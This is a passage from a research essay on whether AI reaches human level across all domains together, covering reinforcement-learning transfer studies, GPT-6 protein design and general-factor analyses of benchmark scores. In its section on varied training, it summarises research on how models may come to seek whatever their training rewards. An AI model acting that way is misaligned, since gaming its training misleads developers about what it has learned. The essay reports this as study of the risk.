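Both copies improved about equally at mathematics, but the one trained to imitate solutions became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. The one trained by reinforcement learning improved at everything in the table, and its internal states changed less. When solving problems, it mainly changed how it used logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas the copy trained by imitation changed its use of many words that had little to do with the task. Reinforcement learning seems to have changed how the model reasoned without altering most of its other knowledge.

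To summarise the results, Huan and colleagues divided the average relative gain in other domains by the average relative gain in mathematics:

transferability index = 100 × (average relative gain elsewhere) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

An index of 100 would mean that other tests gained as much as the mathematics tests. The copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 for other kinds of reasoning, but nearly nine tenths of the gain behind that figure came from the planning test, where the score rose more than sixfold. Without that test, the index would be about 15. The imitators did just as well at planning, so the original model was probably failing for a simple reason, such as not giving its answers in the expected form. The index for tests that need little reasoning was 29.3, and it would be about 5 without CoQA.

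The individual scores are therefore better evidence than the index. The model practised only mathematics but gained 15 points in science and 11 in programming, which is substantial. It gained under 3 points on medical questions, and its score for following instructions hardly changed. Better mathematical reasoning transferred to related technical subjects, but not much beyond them.

### Which domains needed their own training?

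In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) assembled 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. All had answers that a program or another model could check. For each domain, they trained a separate copy of the same pretrained model on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy in all six domains. The results followed very similar patterns for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

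Training in other domains improved the model's performance in mathematics, code and science. It helped little with logic, simulation and tables unless the model had practised those kinds of problem. Scores on easy mathematics and code tests rose readily after training in other domains, but scores on harder tests rose much less, and scores on the hardest barely rose. This counts against the idea that AI will reach human level in all domains at once, because that depends on performance on hard problems, near the top of the human range.

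Training on harder problems didn't make what the model learned more general either. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model mainly on difficult mathematics instead of a mixture, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, an easy programming test, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Its score on one set of table questions fell by 3 points, while its score on a harder set rose by 3.5.

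Other groups' models show that training mainly on mathematics can produce uneven abilities. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero, has 32 billion parameters and scored 47.5% on AIME 2024, while the model of the same size that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six domains scored 34.9%. Open-Reasoner-Zero was also slightly better at graduate-level science. But on zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, it scored 0.5% and the six-domain model scored 45.2%. The comparison favours the six-domain model because its training included such puzzles, but a person who could solve nearly half of the AIME problems would surely solve a few zebra puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero's training in mathematics therefore didn't teach it deduction in the broad sense that Bensinger has in mind.

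One result of the experiment is more encouraging for the idea that AI could reach human level in all domains at once. A model trained on all six domains together did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. Developers may therefore not need much transfer between domains, since they can train a model on all of them together. Cheng and colleagues caution that this may not hold with more domains. Joint training also works only where developers can write problems and check the answers.

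### What has to be there before reinforcement learning?

Research suggests that whether outside training helps in a domain depends largely on what a model can already do occasionally. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained small models, with up to 85 million parameters, in an artificial world with many different rules. The models had to learn to switch to a new action after their own attempts had failed. They made a group of attempts at each problem, and they learned nothing from a group in which every attempt failed.

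The outcome depended on the expected number of groups containing a success with the new action. Below a certain threshold, training only strengthened the old behavior, while above it the models learned the new action and applied it across the rules. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance.

This can create a large gap between two domains. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, it will solve about 160 of the problems at least once. If the chance is one in a million, it will probably solve none. Before training, a developer would see no difference between the two domains, because the model would fail almost every time in both. With training, it might soon master the first but make no progress in the second.

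The same experiment also gives some support to the shared-structure argument. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* suggests that learning was all or nothing because the models had originally learned to switch from all the rules together, so a success on any rule strengthened one shared mechanism. This is a guess, because nobody looked inside the models. If it is right, transfer is strong between tasks that already use the same mechanism. The experiment does not show whether mathematics and medicine use the same mechanism in a large language model.

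*Select and Improve* (2026) found two ways in which reinforcement learning improved reasoning in its experiments. The first was selection, in which the model learned to match problems with reasoning patterns it already had. Selection was quick, taking about 40 training steps in one case, and depended on earlier training that included varied kinds of reasoning. The second was improvement of the patterns themselves. Models that had learned several patterns improved them only when the training problems were hard enough. Selection could easily be mistaken for transfer between domains. If a model can already check its work but rarely does, rewarding it for doing so in mathematics might lead it to check its work in physics as well.

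*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* is more optimistic about what reinforcement learning adds. It argues that reinforcement learning helps on tasks unlike those in training because models learn reusable steps that they can combine in new ways. Models that only imitate worked solutions tend to stay close to the ones they have seen. If this account is right, a new domain should be easy if it needs familiar steps in a new order, and hard if some of the steps are new.

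*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) points out that the model that earns the most reward on training tasks may not earn the most on other tasks. The paper tries to improve generalization through the harness, the software outside the model that controls what it sees in each call. A good harness can divide an unfamiliar task into pieces that each resemble something from training. This could extend a model's existing skills to more domains, but someone has to find a way to divide up the work, and that may be much easier for searching documents than for judging a legal strategy.

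### Does varied training favour general strategies?

Even if training on one subject doesn't transfer far, training on many different tasks might teach something more general. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and other dangerous behaviour, wrote *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

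Training in more environments favors strategies that work in all of them over tricks that work in only one. For example, if a developer has enough compute for 1,200 training episodes, split evenly among the environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be practiced in 300 episodes when there are 4 environments, but in only 12 when there are 100. A strategy that works in every environment can be practiced in all 1,200 episodes in both cases.

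This looks like the mechanism needed for AI to reach human level in all domains at once, but van der Weij and colleagues are worried about the strategy of reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its training will reward and does that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

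Reward-seeking is useful in any environment with a reward, but it can't supply missing knowledge. A model that tries hard to please a grader in chemistry still has to know some chemistry. Variety in training should also favor good habits such as planning ahead or checking a calculation, because they too are useful in many environments, and those habits would raise performance in many domains. The framework covers how common a trait becomes, but not how much it helps in law compared with mathematics.

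### General models that design proteins

The most striking recent case for transfer comes from biology. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could use reasoning and code to design new proteins, which biologists normally do with specialised models. OpenAI wrote that the models seem to draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology as they reason about shapes and interactions (quoted in らぼまる's *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表*, a 2026 Japanese news item). Bensinger would have predicted something close to this.

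A partner company, Onava, produced the laboratory results. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two rounds of tests. In the first, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and chose which candidates to test. Onava tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19%, but rates from separate experiments may not be comparable. In the second round, GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibody fragments, and 128 of 182 new sequences still attached to the target.

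A general model did useful work in a specialised field, with help from specialised tools. On a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion at designing shapes. OpenAI's models were also uneven across protein science. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese summary, GPT-6.2 scored 93% at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, where a specialised program scored 50%. But the GPT-6 models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. Results also varied widely among the five targets, with 18 successful designs for one and only one for another.

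If the models had a general understanding of proteins from physics and chemistry, one might expect it to help with structure prediction too. The results fit better with the view that general reasoning and coding help with some tasks, while others depend on patterns learned only through specialised training. OpenAI also warned that some of the computer test results may partly reflect memorised answers. This is less of a concern for the laboratory tests because the designs were new, though a new design can still be based heavily on published ones.

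### Did the skill transfer, or was it in the data?

The GPT-6 result could reflect coverage rather than transfer. Coverage means that a model is good at a domain because its training data included that domain. Scientific papers, protein databases and code for analysing them are all on the internet, and OpenAI has not published a full account of the models' training data, so the result is not strong evidence of transfer.

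Without knowing a model's training data, we can't tell from a test score whether the model learned a domain directly or through transfer from other domains. In Hernandez and colleagues' terms, a model's effective data in a domain is the data from that domain plus whatever transfers from elsewhere. Suppose one model has read 10 billion tokens of chemistry and gained nothing from other subjects, while a second has read 1 billion and gained the equivalent of 9 billion more from other subjects. Both have an effective 10 billion tokens and should do equally well on a chemistry exam.

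The experiments with Qwen have the same difficulty. Cheng and colleagues suggest that mathematics, code and science improved with training in other domains because the models had seen so much of them in pretraining. Training on logic puzzles, for example, may have brought out mathematical ability that the models already had. This is plausible given other studies they review, in which researchers improved Qwen's mathematics scores with rewards that were random or even known to be wrong. These rewards worked much less well on other families of models. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so Qwen must have learned it earlier.

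Cheng and colleagues also allowed the models 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem and counted any success. Under this scoring, the smaller pretrained model caught up with its trained version, so training had mostly made it more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. The trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its original, so not all of the improvement in mathematics came from bringing out skills the model already had. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining data, the trained models solved puzzles that the original ones couldn't solve in the same number of attempts.

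The cleanest test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with all the chemistry removed from its data, and compare how well they do chemistry. This would be extremely expensive with a leading model, and chemistry would be hard to filter out thoroughly because it turns up in recipes, patents and news stories. Researchers have run similar comparisons on small models. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, trained models with and without code. The models in these experiments are far below expert level, and outsiders can't inspect the training data of models that are near it.

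The difference between transfer and coverage may not matter much in domains that people have written about at length, since either can raise a model to human level. It matters a great deal for work that leaves few records, such as judging whether a supplier is bluffing. In the chemistry example, the first model would have almost no relevant data for such work, while the second might still have the equivalent of billions of tokens from everything else it had read. A few benchmarks in such domains, with reliable human scores, would be better evidence about transfer than another test in mathematics or code, but the same lack of records makes them hard to write.

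## Do test scores reveal one general ability?

If training gives models one general ability, a model that outscores other models in one domain should usually outscore them in other domains too. Researchers can check this with existing test scores, even if they don't know what the training data contained. Psychologists have run the same check on people for more than a century, and they still disagree about what the result means.

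### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Later studies have confirmed this many times. Psychologists measure this link with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no such tendency. In people, two mental tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single quantity, which he called g, for general intelligence.

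One way to look for such a quantity is principal component analysis. Researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and the same spread. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variance, a measure of how much the test takers differ. That sum is the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, then:

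share of variance in the first component = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 55% of the variance in scores. Factor analysis is similar, but it sets aside differences that affect only one test, such as luck or a confusing question. For the same ten tests, a single factor accounts for 50% of the variance. With only a few tests, the first component's percentage can overstate how much the tests have in common, since it would be 20% even for five unrelated tests.

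The formula contains only the number of tests and their correlation, so a high percentage mostly just means that the tests correlate. It doesn't explain why they do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates "psychometric g", a statistical regularity, from "psychological g", a real capacity that causes people to do well on many tests. Psychometric g is like a cost-of-living index, which rises when bread, rent and fuel get more expensive but doesn't make them more expensive.

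The argument that AI will reach human level in all domains at once requires a shared ability that causes performance across domains. It predicts that raising this ability will also raise performance in domains nobody has tested yet, and a summary of past scores can't support that prediction by itself.

### Thomson's separate skills

Godfrey Thomson, another psychologist, showed that tests can correlate in this way without any general ability. *A gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, traces his alternative to experiments with dice in 1916. It describes the dispute, often called a long debate, as rather one-sided, with Thomson and his supporters attacking Spearman's view in paper after paper.

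An invented example shows how Thomson's idea works. Suppose there are four unrelated skills, so people who are good at one are no more likely to be good at another. Each of four exams depends equally on three of these skills.

| Exam | Reading | Arithmetic | Recalling facts | Keeping track of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word problems | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
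| Economics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two exams share two of their three skills, so their scores correlate at 2/3. By the formula, the first component captures 75% of the variance. Factor analysis would find one general factor that exactly accounts for all the correlations. But the example contains no general ability, and the component is just the total of four unrelated skills.

In the mature version of Thomson's theory, each test draws on a sample from a large pool of small abilities, which he called bonds. If every test uses a random half of them, the tests correlate at about 0.5, much as they do in people. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a page of research notes, points out that this model produces the same patterns of correlations as a factor model. We therefore can't tell from correlations alone which theory is right.

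The theories disagree about what happens when a skill improves. In the example, a developer who improves only a model's arithmetic raises its scores in physics, word problems and economics, but not in law. A drawing exam needs none of the four skills, so its scores wouldn't rise no matter how much the "general factor" rose. If a real general ability improved, scores in law and drawing should rise too.

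Pure tests, which each need only one skill, could also show whether test scores reflect one general ability. Noahpinion (2013), an economics blog, worked through a case with two unrelated abilities in which all the tests that mixed the two correlated with each other. A pure test of one ability would not correlate with a pure test of the other, but both would correlate with all the mixed tests. Researchers who found one such pair would probably dismiss the missing correlation as statistical error, so they would need a whole set of pure tests, which are very hard to make.

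### How strong is the factor in language models?

Most researchers who have looked for a general factor in language models have found a dominant one. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used models from Hugging Face, where developers share them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI) examined the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. Krakauer collected scores mainly from developers' own reports. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used public results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and reasoning tasks. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covered only creative work.

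| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance the tests share |

In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in test scores, so most of these figures are unusually high. Some of the difference comes from the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were long, with a median of 300 questions, and that models don't get tired or distracted, so luck affects their scores less than it affects people's. The average correlation among the six shortest tests was 0.63, compared with 0.73 among all twelve. Some of the tests were also near duplicates,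 such as the exams in European and American history, whose scores correlated at 0.97. None of the twelve measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

The general factor seems weaker when the tests are more varied. Krakauer's five benchmarks covered general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics. Epoch AI's data also included operating a computer, understanding video and building virtual factories, and its first component captured only about half the variance. Epoch AI filled in many missing scores using the five most similar models, which may have made models look more alike than they are.

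Even where one general factor dominates, it doesn't fully explain the scores. Ilić and Gignac couldn't fit their data acceptably with a general factor alone, so they added a smaller one for knowledge and reading. Kearns describes earlier work by Burnell and colleagues (2023) that found three separate factors among 29 models, but the small sample makes that result fragile. *AGC-Bench* controlled for fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and found that creative tasks still shared a factor. If one ability explained all the scores and fluid reasoning were a good measure of it, the creative tasks should have had little left in common.

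Epoch AI also found a second component, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks but relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component reflects a developer's priorities more than a model's overall ability. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's data also suggests more than one ability, since assuming four abilities predicted missing scores much better than assuming one.

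Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the general factor they found is intelligence or achievement. A student can do well in ten subjects by being quick to understand anything new, or by having studied all ten. High scores on familiar subjects don't distinguish between these explanations, just as such scores couldn't separate transfer from coverage.

### Did the factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer argues that the factor rose and then fell. He grouped models by release date and analysed each group's scores on four benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the next six months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. He attributes the fall to specialisation, as developers no longer just made models larger but began adding extended reasoning, tools and training for code.

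The last figure is very weak evidence because it comes from only four models. To see how large a first component could arise by chance, Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores on each benchmark, which removes any real link between benchmarks. With seven models, one shuffle in twenty gave a first component above 64%, and with four models this should happen more often. His tests did not confirm a second factor in any period. When he pooled all the models up to each date, the first component on these four benchmarks stayed above 90%.

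The fall from 92% to 80% is more believable, and a five-benchmark set with seven models in each period shows a similar fall, from 92% to 77%. But the benchmarks may have become too easy. If every new model scores between 94% and 97%, the remaining differences are mostly luck, and luck on one test doesn't correlate with luck on another. The factor would then appear to weaken even if the models still had a single shared ability.

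Krakauer also removed the first component from the five-benchmark data and correlated the leftover scores. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively, and he interprets this as a trade-off in which a gain in knowledge, for example, means a loss in code. Most of this result follows from the arithmetic. A component that weights five tests about equally is close to their average, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. If the leftover scores varied equally across the five tests, their correlations would average −0.25 even without any trade-off, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24.

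The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Graduate-level science still correlated with competition mathematics, and school arithmetic with programming. This suggests that models have different relative strengths, but it doesn't suggest that improving at one skill makes a model worse at another.

### Newer models are better at everything

The biggest problem with all these studies is that developers try to improve many skills at once, so test scores could rise together without reflecting one general ability. Cars from 2020 have better brakes and better sound systems than cars from 1990, so the two qualities correlate strongly across all the cars, but improving a car's sound system doesn't improve its brakes.

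AI models' test scores can also correlate strongly when the abilities being tested are unrelated. Suppose developers work on five unrelated abilities and raise the score for each by 20 points a year. They release models evenly over three years, and each score also varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any two of the five tests then correlate at 0.75, and the first component captures 80% of the variance, which is more than the general factor captures in people.

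Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and keeping only how far each model was above or below the line. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in individual benchmarks. After he removed it, the average correlation among the five benchmarks was still 0.71, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance. In the invented example, removing release date would have made the correlations disappear.

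This is good evidence that the factor doesn't only reflect the passage of time. But it doesn't establish a shared ability, because models from the same month also differ in how much money and skill went into them. A rich developer can buy more data for law, mathematics and programming, and beat a poorer one at all three. Adjusting for dates can also hide a real shared ability, because if that ability has grown steadily, subtracting the trend removes most of its effect.

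### Is the factor just a measure of size?

Kearns thinks the general factor mostly measures how large the models are. His work concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks should correlate, and more strongly than either set does with scores on a geography quiz. If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, there is little reason to think the mathematics ones measure mathematics in particular.

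Kearns's data fit part of this account. The average correlation among the 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he adjusted for model size, measured by the number of parameters. A conventional factor analysis found one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and size explained nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then used an S-shaped curve for the scores and let size influence the abilities directly. This analysis found three factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, which he takes as evidence that the general factor was an illusion.

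His own comparison weakens this conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, he got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Changing the curve was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor, and adjusting for size made little difference. Even after he adjusted for size, test scores also still correlated about as strongly as they do in people.

Even if the factor closely followed model size, it could still be a real ability. Larger models may do better on many tests because size raises one ability that all the tests need, in which case adjusting for size would remove the effect of that ability from the scores. Or size may improve many separate skills, as Michaud and colleagues' theory of learning suggests. Kearns's analysis can't show which explanation is correct.

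His three factors do give evidence against a single ability in another way, because they rise at different model sizes. The first to rise matters most for simple tasks, such as counting objects or reading dates. The second is important for detecting sarcasm and judging causes. The third appears mostly in the largest models and helps them follow a long series of changes. If these are separate abilities, even tasks within one set of puzzles become possible at different model sizes.

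*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives each model a separate ability in every domain, and a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on its ability in that question's domain. It then defines a general trait on top of these abilities. This lets researchers measure how much the domains differ instead of assuming that one number is enough to describe a model.

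### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability controls how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do many things.

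Scores rise together in both the deep world and the contingent world, so both produce a strong first component. If developers neglect an ability, it still improves along with the rest in the deep world, but in the contingent world it stays where it is until someone works to improve it.

Epoch AI finds historical evidence for both the contingent world and the deep world. AlphaGo was far better than any person at Go and useless for anything else, which fits the contingent world. Early language models fit the deep world better, since training them to predict fairly unselected web text produced systems that beat specialised models at many language tasks. Epoch AI counts its Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming and long tasks didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training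 data is stronger evidence, though they might spend this money even if training transferred well.

In the transfer experiments, training on mathematics alone improved scores in science and programming but barely changed scores on medical questions. The real world is therefore probably somewhere between these two extremes, with groups of related skills that improve together.

In a mostly contingent world, AI could still reach human level in many domains at about the same time, but the reason would be developers' spending on each domain rather than general pretraining improving them all together. Developers would have to keep paying for progress in each domain, and they would tend to put off those with few customers or expensive data. Epoch AI expects broad improvement to continue in that case for as long as growth and investment can support it.

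### Testing something unusual

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models haven't seen in training. If scores on it follow the general component, the explanation is probably a shared ability. If they don't, developers have probably been improving the usual abilities one by one.

The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed something similar in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Engineers had built Watson for that quiz, so Detterman wanted experts to write new intelligence tests for the machine. In the harder version, Watson would have to take the tests without any data or algorithms supplied for them.

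The test is hard to do because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure what is unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the best models do badly on them. If researchers mostly notice unusual tests that models fail, the published results will make AI look less general than it is.

Haznitrama and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, using adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test taker completes a pattern of shapes. In another, they search boxes for hidden tokens without looking in the same place twice. In the third, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their general capability, as measured by 11 ordinary benchmarks. This looks like the deep world, since few developers are likely to have prioritized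 card sorting.

But the version of the pattern test that used pictures had a correlation of only 0.09 with general capability. The study included ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The low figure may reflect the models' weak vision rather than a separate kind of reasoning. Still, the average over all three tests hid a large difference among them, and a general factor could hide differences in the same way.

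*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 22 models on a larger benchmark of 820 new problems in seven categories, such as logical reasoning, world knowledge and spatial problems. All the problems were private until after the tests, so no model could have trained on them. The models ranked in much the same order in most categories, with a few exceptions. For example, Claude 4.6 Opus did especially well at reasoning about time.

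Patel and colleagues attribute this to how they wrote the problems. In one, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The letterhead includes a ZIP code, which the United States didn't introduce until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. Solving this takes careful reading, some knowledge of history and a willingness to doubt the question. Most of the problems need several kinds of reasoning at once, so Patel and colleagues describe each category as another view of a shared ability rather than a test of a separate skill.

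This is very close to Thomson's explanation, in which scores on different tests correlate because the tests use overlapping skills. The consistent rankings show that models rarely do well on one mixture of skills and badly on another, but not whether the mixtures contain one ability or many. Showing that would take problems that isolate each skill, which the benchmark's designers set out to avoid. But if most real work is also a mixture of skills, a model's general score may be a useful guide to how well it will do that work, even if there is no single underlying ability.

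### What correlations leave out

Factor studies support the premise of a shared ability in the limited sense that one number predicts much of a model's relative performance. They also fit the premise that one learner can improve in many domains through the same training, though most of the models they compare also had post-training. They don't show that the shared factor causes that performance, and they provide little evidence about domains that have no tests.

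These analyses can't support the premises about human performance, because most of them contain no human scores and a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. For example, adding 20 points to every model's geometry score wouldn't change the correlation between geometry and law scores.

As the three-domain example showed, even if one general factor perfectly explains models' scores, the level of that factor needed to match people can differ widely between domains. To find out whether it does, researchers have to compare models with people separately in each domain.

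## Is human level equally hard to reach in every domain?

Most of the evidence is against the premise of aligned thresholds, which is that an AI system reaches human level in law, geometry and every other domain with about the same amount of shared ability. In early 2025, the best models answered science questions better than specialists with PhDs, but solved less than 5% of a set of abstract puzzles that people usually solve in a few minutes. The differences are smaller among work tasks that consist of reading and writing, where the hardest kinds of job are roughly two years of progress behind the easiest.

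### Moravec's paradox

Moravec, the roboticist whose image of a rising tide Davidson borrowed, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is fairly easy to make computers perform as well as adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility (quoted in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology). Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

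In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec roughly estimated that average computers were a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal to them at chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception, movement and common sense. As an example of the gap in arithmetic, William Shanks took several years to calculate pi to 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, and a mistake made every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989, a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

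The usual explanation is that natural selection has been improving animals' vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years. People have done algebra for only a few thousand, too short a time for the brain to have evolved for it. An ordinary person is therefore excellent at seeing and poor at mental arithmetic, though it feels the other way round because seeing takes no effort. This makes human level a higher standard in vision than in arithmetic.

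This greatly changes the θ at which AI matches people. Suppose two domains are equally hard for AI, with a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1 in the equation used earlier, and that people score 30% in the first and 99% in the second. AI matches people at θ = −0.85 in the first domain and at θ = 4.60 in the second. If each unit of θ takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, AI needs about 280,000 times as much to match people in the second domain as in the first.

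Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, writes that how hard a task is for humans at best weakly predicts how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they couldn't outline each cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and proving a deep theorem is hard for both, but people tend to remember the surprising cases. Erdil's claim is therefore weaker than saying that people and machines have opposite strengths, but it still undermines the idea that AI will reach human level in every domain at once.

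The paradox needs some revision for pretrained models. People use language almost without effort, and programmers failed for decades to write down rules for it, yet models learned it from text before they learned advanced mathematics. Physical skills still fit the old pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI compares with people, cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Evolution helps explain how good people are at a task, but how hard the task is for a model depends largely on how the model learns.

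### What makes a domain hard for a model?

Mathematics suits models because people have recorded many examples of it and a computer can check the answers. A nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse is harder to learn from records and harder to check. Nurses rarely write down the small signs they noticed, and a patient's recovery doesn't prove the nurse was wrong, because it may have another cause.

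These conditions affect people too, which is the best reason to expect AI and human ability to vary together to some extent across domains. A weather forecaster can learn from the next day's weather, while someone who predicts wars may wait years for a result. If experts in fields with little feedback aren't very good, AI needs less skill to match them.

But people need far fewer examples than models do. Margondai and colleagues point out that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age thirteen, whereas developers train language models on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. A shortage of examples that barely slows a person down can therefore stop a model from learning a skill. In domains with few records, the human standard may stay high but become much harder for AI to reach.

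### Ten abilities of an educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, measured these differences across ten domains. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. Their domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses. Each domain is worth up to 10 points, so an AI that scores 100 would meet the definition.

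| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, reading and writing but none for storing long-term memories, which includes recalling what a user said yesterday. The total score more than doubled between the two models, but three of the ten scores that make it up didn't change.

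Not all of this is evidence about a shared ability. GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing because the version tested couldn't take in images or sound. Part of the later gain in those domains came from OpenAI adding new kinds of input. The zero for memory has a similar cause. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before they release it, so the model can't store anything new in them, however capable it is. Greater shared ability may therefore never bring AI to human level in memory, because the model lacks a way to keep learning. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a component that continually adjusts the weights.

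Developers work around the gap by having a model read a long record of earlier work each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. A workaround counts toward joint crossing if it lets AI do as well as a person, including on the longer tasks that people manage, just as someone with a poor memory can do well with a notebook.

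The scores also understate how uneven the models are. The mathematics questions stop at about the level of school competitions and calculus, so a model that could prove new theorems would get the same 10 points as GPT-5. The total also hides gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. As of August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there are no comparable scores for newer models.

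In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind propose a more direct test. They also divide cognition into ten parts. They would give the same private tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, then calculate the percentage of people each system outperformed. If AI reached human level in all domains at once, its scores in all ten would rise from near 0% to near 100% at about the same training scale. So far they have published only hypothetical profiles. They say good tests are especially lacking for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which means awareness and control of one's own thinking.

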